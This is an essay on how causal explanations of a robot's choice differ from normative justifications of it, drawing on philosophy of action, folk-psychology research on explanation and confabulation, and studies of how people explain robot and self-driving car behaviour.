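# Causal explanation and normative justification of machine choices

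## What is the difference between explaining a choice and justifying it?

A causal explanation of a choice is an account of what actually produced it. A normative justification, or justification for short, is an account of why the choice was acceptable by some standard. Philosophers have long distinguished the two in writing about human action. The distinction now also matters to people who build and supervise robots, because a robot that works among people has to follow many rules at once, some of those rules conflict, and anyone who sees it break one is likely to ask why.

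Suppose a home-care robot has two rules. It must not disclose the resident's medical details to outsiders, and it must give anyone helping her in an emergency the facts they need. One evening the resident collapses. A neighbour hears the fall, comes in and asks what is wrong with her, and the robot replies that she has diabetes and took insulin an hour ago. The next day the resident's daughter asks the robot, "Why did you tell him that?" She may want to know what happened inside the robot, including what its sensors registered, which rules it applied and how it compared the alternatives. Or she may want to know whether it was all right to tell a neighbour about her mother's illness. A full answer to one of these questions can leave the other unanswered.

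A norm is a rule or standard for what an agent must, may or must not do. The robot faced a norm conflict, a situation in which every available action breaks at least one norm. Speaking broke the rule of confidentiality, and silence would have broken the rule about helpers. An agent's priorities are the ranking or numerical weights it uses to decide which norm to break. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 3 for breaching confidentiality and 10 for failing a helper, and the robot picks whichever action has the lowest total penalty. The robot therefore speaks. The weights, the selection procedure and the sensor readings together causally explain this choice, but they do not yet justify it. If the designers had swapped the two numbers, the robot would have kept quiet while the woman lay on the floor, and an engineer could have explained that choice just as exactly.

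### Three kinds of reason

People confuse justifying a choice with explaining it in large part because justifications cite reasons, and so does one familiar sort of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way revised in 2024, distinguishes three roles that a reason can play. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which an agent acted. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains the action; it need not favour the action, and the agent need not have considered it.

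An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* has a plain example. A government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, and that is a normative reason for it. The same consideration may be the government's motivating reason. But some of the ministers may own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and they may bring in the tax for the sake of those shares. Child health still favours the tax in that case; it just has nothing to do with why the ministers acted. (In the current version a corrupt Chancellor wants to help her husband's drinks company, and the company's gain is no normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to tax anything.)

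The argument for treating explanatory reasons as a separate kind comes from cases where people act on false beliefs. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so no normative reason favours the killing, and even real infidelity would hardly have favoured it. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello, and he would cite it as his reason, but it cannot explain her death because it never happened. The fact that he believes in it does explain her death, and so does his jealousy, although jealousy is not among the things he weighs up. For much of the late twentieth century, most philosophers took motivating reasons to be mental states, especially beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes this as a minority view, partly because people usually deliberate about the world, as Othello does when he broods over what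 he thinks Desdemona has done, and only occasionally about their own minds.

Similar distinctions apply to the robot. The resident was in danger, and the neighbour could help if he knew her condition. These facts were a normative reason to tell him. The weights of 3 and 10 were explanatory reasons. It is harder to say whether the robot had a motivating reason, because a motivating reason is something that an agent sees in an action, and it is far from obvious that a robot sees anything in what it does. People often talk as if it does when they give a reason explanation, which is an everyday explanation that cites the agent's own beliefs, desires or valuings ("it wanted to help her"). A causal explanation of the robot's choice can be complete without settling whether such talk is literally true.

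Norms are sources of normative reasons. British etiquette prescribes a handshake at a first meeting, so a person in Britain has a reason to shake a new acquaintance's hand. Where etiquette prescribes a kiss on both cheeks, people have a reason to do that instead. But a single norm seldom settles what someone ought to do. For example, a joke may be funny, which is a reason to tell it, but also embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. Philosophers call these pro tanto reasons, meaning that each counts to some extent. What the joker ought to do all things considered depends on whether one reason defeats the other. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, he ought to stay silent. If neither reason prevails, he may tell the joke, but it is not true that he ought to.

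In a norm conflict, it is easy to find a pro tanto reason for what the robot did, because each norm supplies one for the action that keeps it. A robot that had let the woman lie there could have cited her privacy. A justification must also show that the reasons for the action were not outweighed by the reasons against it.

Philosophers disagree about how reasons combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to adding them up like weights on a scale. A reason's force may change with the context, some pairs of reasons may not be comparable, and some moral reasons, such as that an act would take an innocent life, may "silence" competing considerations rather than merely outweigh them. Designers who have a robot add up costs using fixed weights take a side in this dispute, even if they don't mean to.

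### Accounts that explain, justify, do both or do neither

An account of a choice can explain it, justify it, do both, or do neither.

| | The account shows the choice to be acceptable | The account does not show the choice to be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The account gives what produced the choice | "We taxed sugary drinks to reduce child obesity," from ministers who did it for that reason | Galahad sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and believes that the pins will destroy them |
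| The account does not give what produced the choice | "We taxed sugary drinks to reduce child obesity," from ministers who did it for their shares | A shopper takes the right-hand one of several identical items because of a bias to the right, and says that it was the best of them |

The Galahad example comes from *Reasons for Action* (2009), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry on the subject. Galahad's hatred and superstition fully explain what he is doing, but they don't justify it, because his beliefs are false and his desires are crazy.

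The same sentence about child obesity appears twice in the table. A listener cannot tell which government is speaking from the sentence's wording or from the quality of the grounds it gives. To find out, the listener needs evidence about what the ministers discussed, what they owned, and what they would have done if the shares had been in a sugar company.

A rationalisation is a justification that cites reasons the agent did not act on when making the choice. The shareholding ministers' statement is one, and it is awkward to deal with because its grounds are good, so a critic who attacks them will lose the argument. The shopper's statement is also a rationalisation, but it fails because identical items give no ground for preferring any of them.

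Rationalisers are not necessarily lying. The shopper represents the subjects of real experiments, who tended to pick the right-hand item from a set of identical ones and then, unaware of the bias, cited some superior feature of it. Psychologists call this confabulation. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more charitable reading, which it attributes to the philosopher Constantine Sandis. Perhaps the bias made the right-hand item look better, and the shopper took it because it looked better. On that reading her statement, like Galahad's, accurately reports what moved her but does not justify the choice. The experiments alone do not show which reading is correct.

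The table also leaves out mixed motives. Someone may vacuum early in the morning both because they will have no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. An account that mentions only the lack of time is true and justifies the vacuuming fairly well, but it conceals the other motive.

An action can be justified even if the agent deserves no credit for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a case from the philosopher Julia Markovits in which a person runs into a burning house to save a child, but only in the hope of praise and a reward. The rescue was right, but it is no credit to the rescuer, who could not be counted on to do the same with no one watching. Whether a machine deserves credit may hardly matter, but the point about reliability still applies. What a system will do next depends on what produced its last choice, however good the justification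 for that choice may be.

### Justification and excuse

In "A Plea for Excuses", a 1957 address, the Oxford philosopher of language J. L. Austin distinguished two defences that someone accused of doing wrong can offer. If they offer a justification, they argue that the action was right. If they offer an excuse, they admit that it was wrong but argue that they are not to blame, or not wholly to blame, for a reason such as ignorance, accident or coercion. Suppose a host serves his guests a poisoned cake. He has an excuse if he didn't know about the poison and couldn't have known. He may have a justification if the guests were psychopaths who were about to kill his family.

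The distinction is less sharp than these examples suggest. Justifications and excuses both clear the accused of blame, as Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses*, whereas a defence such as diplomatic immunity keeps a person out of court without clearing them. Justifications and excuses clear the accused in different ways, but philosophers have struggled to agree on what the difference is.

When norms conflict, a justification cannot deny that the agent broke one of them. The care robot did disclose a diagnosis. Criminal lawyers handle this by separating the offence from the defence, so the accused can have done the forbidden thing and also had sufficient reason to do it. Legal theorists disagree about whether a justified breach is still a wrong of some kind or only looked like one until all the facts were known. On either view the breach needs a justification, and citing the norm that the robot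 kept is only the start of one.

Excuses apply less easily to machines, because an excuse presupposes someone whom it would otherwise make sense to blame. Perhaps nobody can blame a robot for anything, and only its makers can have or lack an excuse. We can still ask whether the robot's actions are justified. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) make the point in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that even a rudimentary artificial agent can harm or benefit people, and that we can sensibly assess its actions in those terms without holding it responsible for them.

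### Davidson's argument that the real reason is a cause

Suppose the ministers in both governments knew that the tax would reduce obesity, cared about this at least a little, and passed the tax. What makes child health the real reason in one government and a pretext in the other? The most influential answer is causal. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave it in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which is now the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

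The paper went against the prevailing philosophical view of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, that giving someone's reason makes an action intelligible by fitting it into a pattern of rules, purposes and circumstances, and has nothing to do with finding a cause. On Davidson's account, an agent who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude (a desire, a principle, a sense of duty) towards actions with a certain feature, and believes that this action has the feature. He calls this pair a primary reason. A primary reason explains an action only under a particular description. A man who flips a switch to light the room may also alert a prowler. He has done only one thing, but his wish for light explains it as flipping the switch, not as alerting the prowler. Likewise, the care robot's single utterance both informed a helper and disclosed a diagnosis, and the daughter's question was about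 the disclosure.

Davidson argues that showing an action was reasonable in light of the agent's attitudes and beliefs is not enough to explain it. Someone may have a reason to do something, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, makes the trip reasonable, but Larry went only for the haircut. A defender of the older view, that showing reasonableness is enough, can add that the agent must have acted because of the reason, but then has to explain this "because". Davidson's explanation is that Larry's desire for a haircut and his belief that he could get one caused the trip, while his desire for soda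 and his belief that Gus sold it did not.

One objection to treating reasons as causes was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a man does not count as intentionally signalling a turn unless he intends to signal one. Davidson replies that the logical connection is between the descriptions, and the events themselves are still distinct. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are two separate things. Another objection was that causes require laws and that nobody knows any strict law linking reasons to actions. Davidson answers that we can be certain a rock broke a window without being able to state the law that covers the case. Such a law only has to exist, perhaps in the vocabulary of physics.

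Davidson calls any explanation by the agent's reason a "rationalization", which can mislead because he doesn't mean that the reason is a pretence. In his usage, the honest ministers rationalise their tax and the shareholders do not. He also grants that every such explanation justifies the action in an "anaemic" sense, since it shows that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. Galahad's pins are justified in this sense, but a full justification must also satisfy somebody else's standard.

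If the real reason for an action is the one that caused it, an agent can be sincerely wrong about why they acted. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles and wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. This person may sincerely say they did it to spare Charles pain when the other motive was the cause.

Speaks (2004) points out in the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that the argument works by elimination, since the main case for causes is that there is no real alternative. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, accepts the demand behind the argument. She agrees that listing what could have counted in favour of an action, from the agent's point of view, does not yet explain why the agent did it. She adds that this demand does not require a cause, unless one thinks that every explanation of a happening is causal.

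### Answers without causes, and causes of the wrong kind

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, resists the causal picture. He argues that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and that good reasons are facts about the world. If a state of the agent's mind always explains the action, then the reasons that explain what people do are never the reasons that favour doing it. In Hieronymi's example, Erin leaves a room because the meeting is over. She takes the end of the meeting, not her own psychology, to favour leaving. In 2000 Dancy held that the consideration itself explains the action. On that view, if Erin is mistaken and the meeting is still going on, something false explains why she left, which most philosophers find unacceptable. By 2014 Dancy had retreated to the claim that what explains her leaving is that she left for the reason that the meeting was over, which can be true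 even if the meeting was not over. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the fact that explains the action is now different from the consideration that motivated it, which is the result Dancy set out to prevent.

Neither version explains what made the end of the meeting Erin's reason, rather than some other consideration she also had in mind. Other non-causalists try to explain this. They hold that we explain an action by its goal, and that counterfactuals, meaning alternative actions or settings that we compare with the actual one, show which goal the person acted for. Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it had it been healthy but not delicious, and would not have eaten it had it been delicious but not healthy, then health was her reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this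 view deny that causal relations between mental states and movements make such counterfactuals true, and a causalist will ask what else could make them true.

The causal theory has its own difficulty, which Davidson himself did much to expose. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief favoured letting go and caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur after the action. For example, a gunman shoots at a man he means to kill and misses widely, but the shot panics some wild pigs, which trample the man to death.

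So the reason must cause the action in the right way, and Davidson wrote in 1973 that he despaired of spelling out what the right way is. Some philosophers require that the intention be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who meant to let go would have opened his hands differently on a stickier rope, but the unnerved climber would not have. Harry Frankfurt looked at what guides a movement while it is happening, whereas Davidson had looked at what came before it. The natural remedy for the case of the pigs is to require that events follow the agent's plan. Hieronymi avoids the problem. On her account, to explain Erin's leaving is to say that Erin took certain considerations to settle the question of whether to leave, thereby intended to leave, and carried out that intention. These steps are too closely connected for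 a deviant causal chain to come between them, and the account takes no side on causation. But, as she admits, it doesn't analyse what it is to settle a question.

Deviance is easy to imagine in a machine. Suppose the care robot's emergency rule overloads its processor, and the speech unit then malfunctions and reads the medical record aloud. The rule both favoured and caused the disclosure, but the robot did not apply the rule. An engineer who reported only that the emergency rule was active and that the disclosure followed from it would be giving a true but misleading account.

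In judging such accounts, the dispute between causalists and their opponents matters less than their agreement that an agent can have a reason, and do what it supports, without acting for that reason. So a norm in the robot's memory that supports what the robot did does not prove that the norm affected the choice. Both sides can also use the asparagus test, which anyone can run on a robot by removing a norm or changing its weight and checking whether the choice changes. The test is fallible. If two norms are each sufficient for a choice, removing either one alone will change nothing, and a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered.

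### Can a reasonable mistake justify?

Suppose the resident was lying on the floor with her eyes shut, doing her back exercises, and the robot's normally reliable sensors mistakenly registered a fall. Was the disclosure justified?

Philosophers disagree about whether the existence of a normative reason depends only on the facts. Objectivists hold that it does, while perspectivists hold that it depends partly on what the agent knows or reasonably believes. In a standard example from Bernard Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol with ice, which he has every ground for thinking is gin. Perspectivists say he has a normative reason to drink it, and objectivists deny this. Perspectivists argue that people seldom know all the relevant facts but often act rationally anyway, and that if acting rationally means acting for reasons that make the action rational, these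 people must have such reasons. Objectivists can reply that rationality requires only that actions fit the agent's beliefs, provided those beliefs are rational, so a rational action may still be unjustified. On this view, the host who innocently serves the poisoned cake does the wrong thing but has an excuse. Much of the objectivist case therefore depends on Austin's distinction between justifications and excuses.

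Some examples pose a serious problem for objectivism. Judith Thomson imagined that, by a coincidence nobody could foresee, flipping the light switch at home will cause a flash next door that burns the neighbour. If all the facts count, as objectivists hold, you ought not to flip the switch. Thomson accepted this, but many people cannot. Perspectivists add that reasons are supposed to guide us, and that facts outside our knowledge cannot do so. But "cannot" is ambiguous here. A person at a desk can drive, in one sense, even when the car is miles away, and in the same sense a person can act on a fact he has yet to learn. There also seem to be reasons that nobody could knowingly act on. Nate loves successful surprise parties, and one is waiting for him at home. This seems to be a reason for him to go home, but it would stop being one if he found out about the party.

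A third course is to accept two verdicts. The robot ought to have said nothing given all the facts, but it may have been right to speak given what its sensors registered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we consider what we ought to do given all the facts when we deliberate or take advice, and what an agent ought to have done given its beliefs when we assess its rationality or blameworthiness. Having both verdicts also helps locate a robot's fault. If its choice was wrong given the facts but right given its readings, the fault lies in the sensors. If the choice was wrong even given its readings, better sensors will not help, and someone should examine its priorities. A justification that does not state which information it relies on makes these two cases harder to tell apart.

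### How AI researchers use the word

Research on explainable AI commonly defines a justification as something that tells people why a decision is a good one, whether or not it also tells them how the system made it. This definition is close to the philosophers' notion and permissive in the same way, since it covers both the honest ministers' statement about child obesity and the shareholders' identical statement. Under this definition, a developer can give justifications for a system whose inner workings nobody understands without claiming anything false about those workings, as long as no one takes the justification for a causal explanation.

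Many learning systems do poorly at both explaining and justifying their choices. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward, and a popular way to make such agents behave well is to let human feedback shape the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik object that an agent trained this way can offer no real justification beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". That answer is incomplete as a causal explanation because it leaves out what the agent responded to in the particular case, and it doesn't justify the choice unless someone shows that the reward tracks what matters. Knoks and Slavkovik remark that someone who serves a vegan lunch can justify it well enough with "I thought it was the right thing to do", but people would be slower to take a machine's word for it. A robot that reasons from explicit norms can do better by deriving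 a justification from them, but whether those norms also caused the choice is a separate factual question.

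## How do people explain actions, and do they explain robots the same way?

People who ask why someone did something seldom say whether they want a cause or a justification, and the most common kind of answer gives some of each. Such answers rely on folk psychology, the untaught theory of minds and behaviour that most adults share. Many roboticists take their account of it from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who argues in *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005) that people have a small set of conceptual tools for explaining behaviour and choose among them based first on whether they regard the behaviour as intentional.

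### What counts as intentional

On this theory, people call an action intentional when it meets five conditions:

1. The agent desired an outcome.
2. The agent believed that the action would lead to that outcome.
3. The agent intended to perform the action.
4. The agent had the skill to perform it.
5. The agent was aware of fulfilling the intention while acting.

A beginner who aims a dart at the bull's-eye and hits it fails the fourth condition. She threw the dart intentionally, but most people would attribute the hit to luck. The theory also distinguishes desires from intentions. People can desire almost anything, including certain behavior from others, but they can intend only their own actions. Desires are inputs to reasoning, while intentions result from it and commit the agent to acting.

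In daily life, people judge whether an action is intentional from quick cues, without checking each condition. The conditions define the limits of the concept, and people use them to settle disagreements about whether someone acted on purpose.

### Four modes of explanation

People explain unintentional behaviour with cause explanations, such as "She was nervous because she really wanted to win the game." This mentions a desire, but the desire made her nervous without her considering it and deciding to be nervous.

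People explain intentional behaviour in three ways. A reason explanation cites the beliefs, desires or valuings on which the agent based the decision to act. A valuing is a liking or dislike for the action or its outcome. One student explained her choice of degree by saying that she wanted to go to graduate school in counselling psychology and thought psychology was the right background for it. A causal history of reasons explanation cites whatever lay behind the agent's reasons, as in "Anne invited Ben for dinner because she is friendly." Anne's friendliness gave rise to her reasons, but the speaker is not claiming that she thought, "I am friendly, so I should invite Ben." Upbringing, culture and bodily states can also give rise to reasons, and only about a fifth of causal history explanations cite character traits. People give an enabling factor explanation when they take the intention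 for granted and explain how the agent managed to carry it out, as in "She hit her free throws because she had practiced them all week."

The daughter who asked why the care robot had told a neighbour about her mother's diabetes could get an answer in any of these modes. "The speech unit malfunctioned" gives a cause and presents the disclosure as an accident. "It thought he could help her if he knew" gives a reason. "The designers set a higher penalty for failing a helper than for breaching confidentiality" gives the causal history of that reason, and "It had her medical record in memory" gives an enabling factor. Only the answer about the designers mentions the robot's priorities. A speaker could also present those priorities as a reason, by saying the robot cared more about her mother's safety than her mother's privacy. But "It thought he could help her if he knew" sounds complete without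 mentioning them.

She would also most likely get that kind of answer. In a 1999 study of 20 behaviours, Malle found that the more intentional people rated a behaviour, the more likely they were to explain it by reasons rather than causes, with a correlation of .90 or more. When people take a behaviour to be intentional, about 80% of their explanations cite reasons. They turn to causal history when they know something general about the agent or the situation but not what the agent had in mind, so they use it more for other people than for themselves, and more for groups than for individuals.

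The wording of the question also affects the explanation. In one study of difficult actions, people cited enabling factors in 95% of their explanations when asked "How was this possible?" but in only 10% when asked "For what reason?" Someone who wants to know a robot's priorities may therefore have to ask about them directly, because the answer to a bare "why" is usually a reason.

### Why a reason explanation blurs the two questions

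Malle identifies two defining features of reason explanations, subjectivity and rationality. Subjectivity means that the explainer takes the agent's point of view and cites what the agent had in mind, whether or not it was true. For example, someone who explains why a woman rushed off by saying "She thought she was late for her class" implies that she may not have been late. Her belief still explains her action because it guided her.

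Rationality means that the agent's beliefs, desires and valuings must together make the action reasonable for that agent. Rushing off makes sense for someone who thinks she is late, but not for someone who thinks she has plenty of time or does not care about being punctual. Because listeners assume that actions are rational in this sense, an explainer can mention one of these reasons and let them infer the rest. An explainer who says that a woman rushed off because she thought she was late need not add that she wanted to be on time and expected rushing to help.

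A reason explanation thus makes both a causal claim and an evaluative one. It purports to name what moved the agent, which on Davidson's argument is a cause, and it presents the action as sensible. Listeners do not seem to separate these claims when deciding whether to accept the explanation. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni asked people to rate or generate explanations of other people's behaviour, and tested whether they favoured explanations that were simple and that gave the behaviour rational support. Participants favoured both qualities when the explanations differed in what the person liked and disliked, but only rational support when they differed in what the person knew or believed. Favouring rational support is reasonable when people mostly act sensibly, but it also means that an explanation can seem more credible because it makes an act look reasonable, without any separate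 evidence that the cited reason moved the agent.

An agent's beliefs and desires can rationally support an action without making it morally acceptable. "He broke the window because he wanted her jewellery and thought nobody was at home" makes a burglary intelligible, but nobody would take it for a defence. The burglar's reasons justify what he did only in Davidson's "anaemic" sense.

A burglar's explanation clearly does not justify his action, because his aim is bad. The difference between explanation and justification is harder to see when the aim is good and the only doubt is whether it should have taken priority. If a robot discloses confidential information and the explanation is "It thought he could help her if he knew," the aim is one that everyone shares. A listener may well accept the disclosure along with the explanation, even though the explanation leaves out the rule of confidentiality.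 Ordinary conversation requires only one reason, so an agent in a norm conflict can explain itself in the normal way without mentioning the norm it broke. A justification has to address that norm.

### Choosing an explanation to manage blame

People also choose a mode of explanation for its effect on the listener. A racquetball player who has hit his opponent will tend to say "I didn't see you," a cause explanation that presents the blow as an accident. If he cannot deny that he acted intentionally, he can still choose between giving reasons and giving causal history. Malle reports that people offer more reasons, and especially more beliefs, when they want an agent to look rational, and that they prefer causal history when they want to play down the agent's deliberation and responsibility. For example, someone who has just shouted at a colleague might say, "I grew up in a house where everybody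 shouted."

Small changes in wording can also show whether a speaker endorses the reason they give. Someone asked why a friend is skipping dessert may reply, "She thinks she's been gaining weight." If the speaker left out "she thinks", they would be vouching for the weight gain themselves rather than only reporting the friend's belief.

None of this has to be deliberate. The racquetball player may be trying to make a good impression, or he may have persuaded himself that he didn't see his opponent. Either way, the mode of explanation he chose doesn't show how the blow came about. The motive to reduce blame is also strongest when someone has broken a norm, which is when listeners most need an accurate account.

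### Sincere reasons that miss the cause

Even honest people with no blame to avoid can be wrong about why they acted. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied it when the researchers suggested that position might have had an effect.

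In another of the experiments, students first memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across several such pairs, the memorised words doubled the share of target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students tended to explain their answers by some feature of the product, saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

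Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people draw on shared theories about what usually causes what, and report whichever cause seems plausible. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson noted that outsiders who only hear a situation described tend to name the same influences as the people who were in it. If the participants had been looking inward, they should have known something the outsiders did not.

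Critics have attacked both the tests and the conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objected that many of the influences appeared only when the researchers compared groups. A student who has memorised "ocean–moon" can hardly observe how their group differs from one that has not. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report their current thoughts quite reliably, but that asking them "why" afterwards invites them to guess. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), suggested that the shoppers compared the stockings one after another and leaned towards the later ones. Position would then have influenced the choice only by setting the order of comparison, and shoppers who denied choosing by position would have been right.

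These criticisms count against the claim that people have almost no insight into their own minds, but they do less to support the shoppers' explanations. Even if the order of comparison explains the shoppers' choices, a finer knit does not, because all the stockings had the same knit. At most, the last pair seemed finer to them, which is Constantine Sandis's charitable reading.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a more recent experiment on moral opinions, which come closer to the justifications that a robot might give. The researchers gave 160 volunteers a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard and asked how far they agreed with 12 statements, which were general moral principles for some volunteers and issues then in the news for others. When the volunteers folded the first page over, a slip of paper on it stuck to the back of the clipboard and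 came off, exposing a version in which two of the statements had the opposite meaning. The ratings did not change, so someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The researchers then asked the volunteers to read out some of their answers and explain them.

Sixty-nine percent of the volunteers accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own view, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer at least once. Those arguments could not have been reports of what had led the volunteers to the answers they were defending, because they had not given those answers.

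The experiment shows that people can produce a coherent moral argument for an answer within moments of giving the opposite one. The coherence of such an argument is therefore poor evidence that it describes how the speaker reached the view. There are several reasons to resist more dramatic readings. Some volunteers may have missed a changed word and been thinking of the original statement. Others may have noticed that something was wrong but felt awkward about disowning a rating in their own handwriting. Many people see some force on both sides of a contested question, so a person who argues for surveillance may be drawing on considerations that she does hold, although they did not decide her answer. And because the experiment used a conjuring trick to break the link between an answer and its reasons, it cannot show how often that link is missing in ordinary life.

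### How people explain robots

Maartje de Graaf and Malle proposed in *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017) that robots should explain their intentional actions as people do, by citing reasons in the language of beliefs and desires. The proposal assumes that people already think of robots in these terms. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), de Graaf and Malle compared people's explanations of matched human and robot behaviours. People used the same conceptual tools for both, but used some at different rates.

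Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, add a condition to the proposal. To explain itself as people expect, a robot must be able to tell its intentional actions from its accidents, and must explain the accidents by citing only causes, not reasons. Otherwise, a care robot that disclosed information because its speech unit malfunctioned might say it did so out of concern for the patient.

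Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, showed 90 Swedish university students photographs of eight kitchen scenes in which "Ellis" did things such as mop the floor, burn a cake and lie about having cooked the dinner. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and how plausible they found seven types of explanation. Their judgments of the woman and the robot were very similar, except for systematic differences in how plausibly goals and dispositions explained the behaviour. An obvious weakness of the method is that the written descriptions already mentioned lying and being "happy to be in the kitchen", which encouraged the students to think of the robot as having a mind.

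Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had people explain a car's behavior in their own words. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each featuring a blue car. Each of 54 people watched seven of the animations, learned where the blue car was heading and answered four questions: what the car did, why it took these actions over different ones to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes to the situation would have made it act differently. Half read about a "car" and half about a "self-driving car". A separate group of 382 people then rated 986 of the answers to the last three questions.

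The writers mentioned purposes even when nobody had asked for them. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases expressing a purpose, most often some form of "wait to". The writers attributed about as much purpose to the self-driving car as to the ordinary one. The type of car a writer had in mind did not significantly predict how much raters thought the answer was about goals, desires or intentions (p = .4), or how good they thought it was (p = .44), and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no difference.

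This last result is better evidence about the writers than about the raters. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people like explanations that cite purposes equally well for persons and machines, but they varied the label only for the writers. Their questions to the raters referred to a self-driving car. Whether a listener would judge the same explanation differently if it concerned a human driver remains untested.

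Raters preferred explanations that they saw as being about the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this feature predicted perceived quality and trust better than any other the researchers measured. But the same people judged both how purposive an explanation was and how good it was, so a generally favourable impression may have raised both scores. The comparison between the prompts avoids that problem and gives a more modest result. Answers about why the car acted and answers about what influenced it were both rated higher than answers about what would have changed its behaviour, by about the same small margin.

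In one scene, the blue car turns right and stops at a crossing. One writer explained that the car acted in order to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, and raters gave this explanation an average of 4.8 out of 5. It names two norms that everyone approves of, so it could also serve as a justification. But the writers had seen only the car's movements, and the researchers had animated the scenes, so no driving system had decided anything. The raters were judging how satisfying the explanation was, and they could find it satisfying even though it described no real decision. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether such explanations help people predict what a vehicle will do. They also warn that saying "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" after an accident could draw attention away from the people who designed the car.

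Counterfactual explanations scored low in the study by Gyevnar and colleagues, but they had done better in an earlier experiment by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne, who told people about an app that works out whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. People were more satisfied with "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with a statement of what had caused the result. Gyevnar and colleagues suspect that people want something else from a system they regard as an agent, and they point out that counterfactuals about an agent come in two forms. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the surroundings and identifies what made the car stop. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" changes the action and gives a reason in favor of stopping. Only the first kind is evidence about what produced the choice.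 The second belongs in a justification, and it would be true even if the car had stopped because of a flat battery.

People seldom volunteer either form when they imagine a robot explaining itself. According to *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the explanations people expect from robots mostly cite perception, desire and thinking. They rarely cite feeling or choice, and only two explanations in the study explicitly mentioned an alternative course of action. In a norm conflict, the alternative is the action that would have followed the norm the robot broke, so an explanation that meets people's expectations is likely to omit it.

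Folk psychology also leads people to credit robots with mental abilities they lack. In an experiment that Thellman and de Graaf report, 155 people watched a video in which a man or woman tried to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while Pepper was looking away. Afterwards, 19% of the viewers explained Pepper's behaviour by attributing to it a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots like Pepper mostly lack the capacity for such beliefs about other minds. In a later bargaining task, the viewers who had attributed this belief to Pepper were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot.

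Listeners normally fill in a reason explanation from their own knowledge of people, as they do with the woman who rushed off to class. They may use the same knowledge when a robot gives the explanation. Someone who hears "I thought he could help her" from a care robot may assume that it also considered how embarrassed the patient would be and how far the neighbour could be trusted. If it considered neither, the listener has misunderstood how the robot made its choice, even though the robot said nothing false.

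### Building explanations from beliefs, goals and valuings

Taking a robot's reasons from the structure that controls its behaviour can give them more substance. Programmers have long built agents on the belief–desire–intention (BDI) model, in which the software keeps explicit records of the agent's beliefs, goals and adopted plans. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, add valuings to this model, following Malle's list of reasons, and show how to turn the records into explanations.

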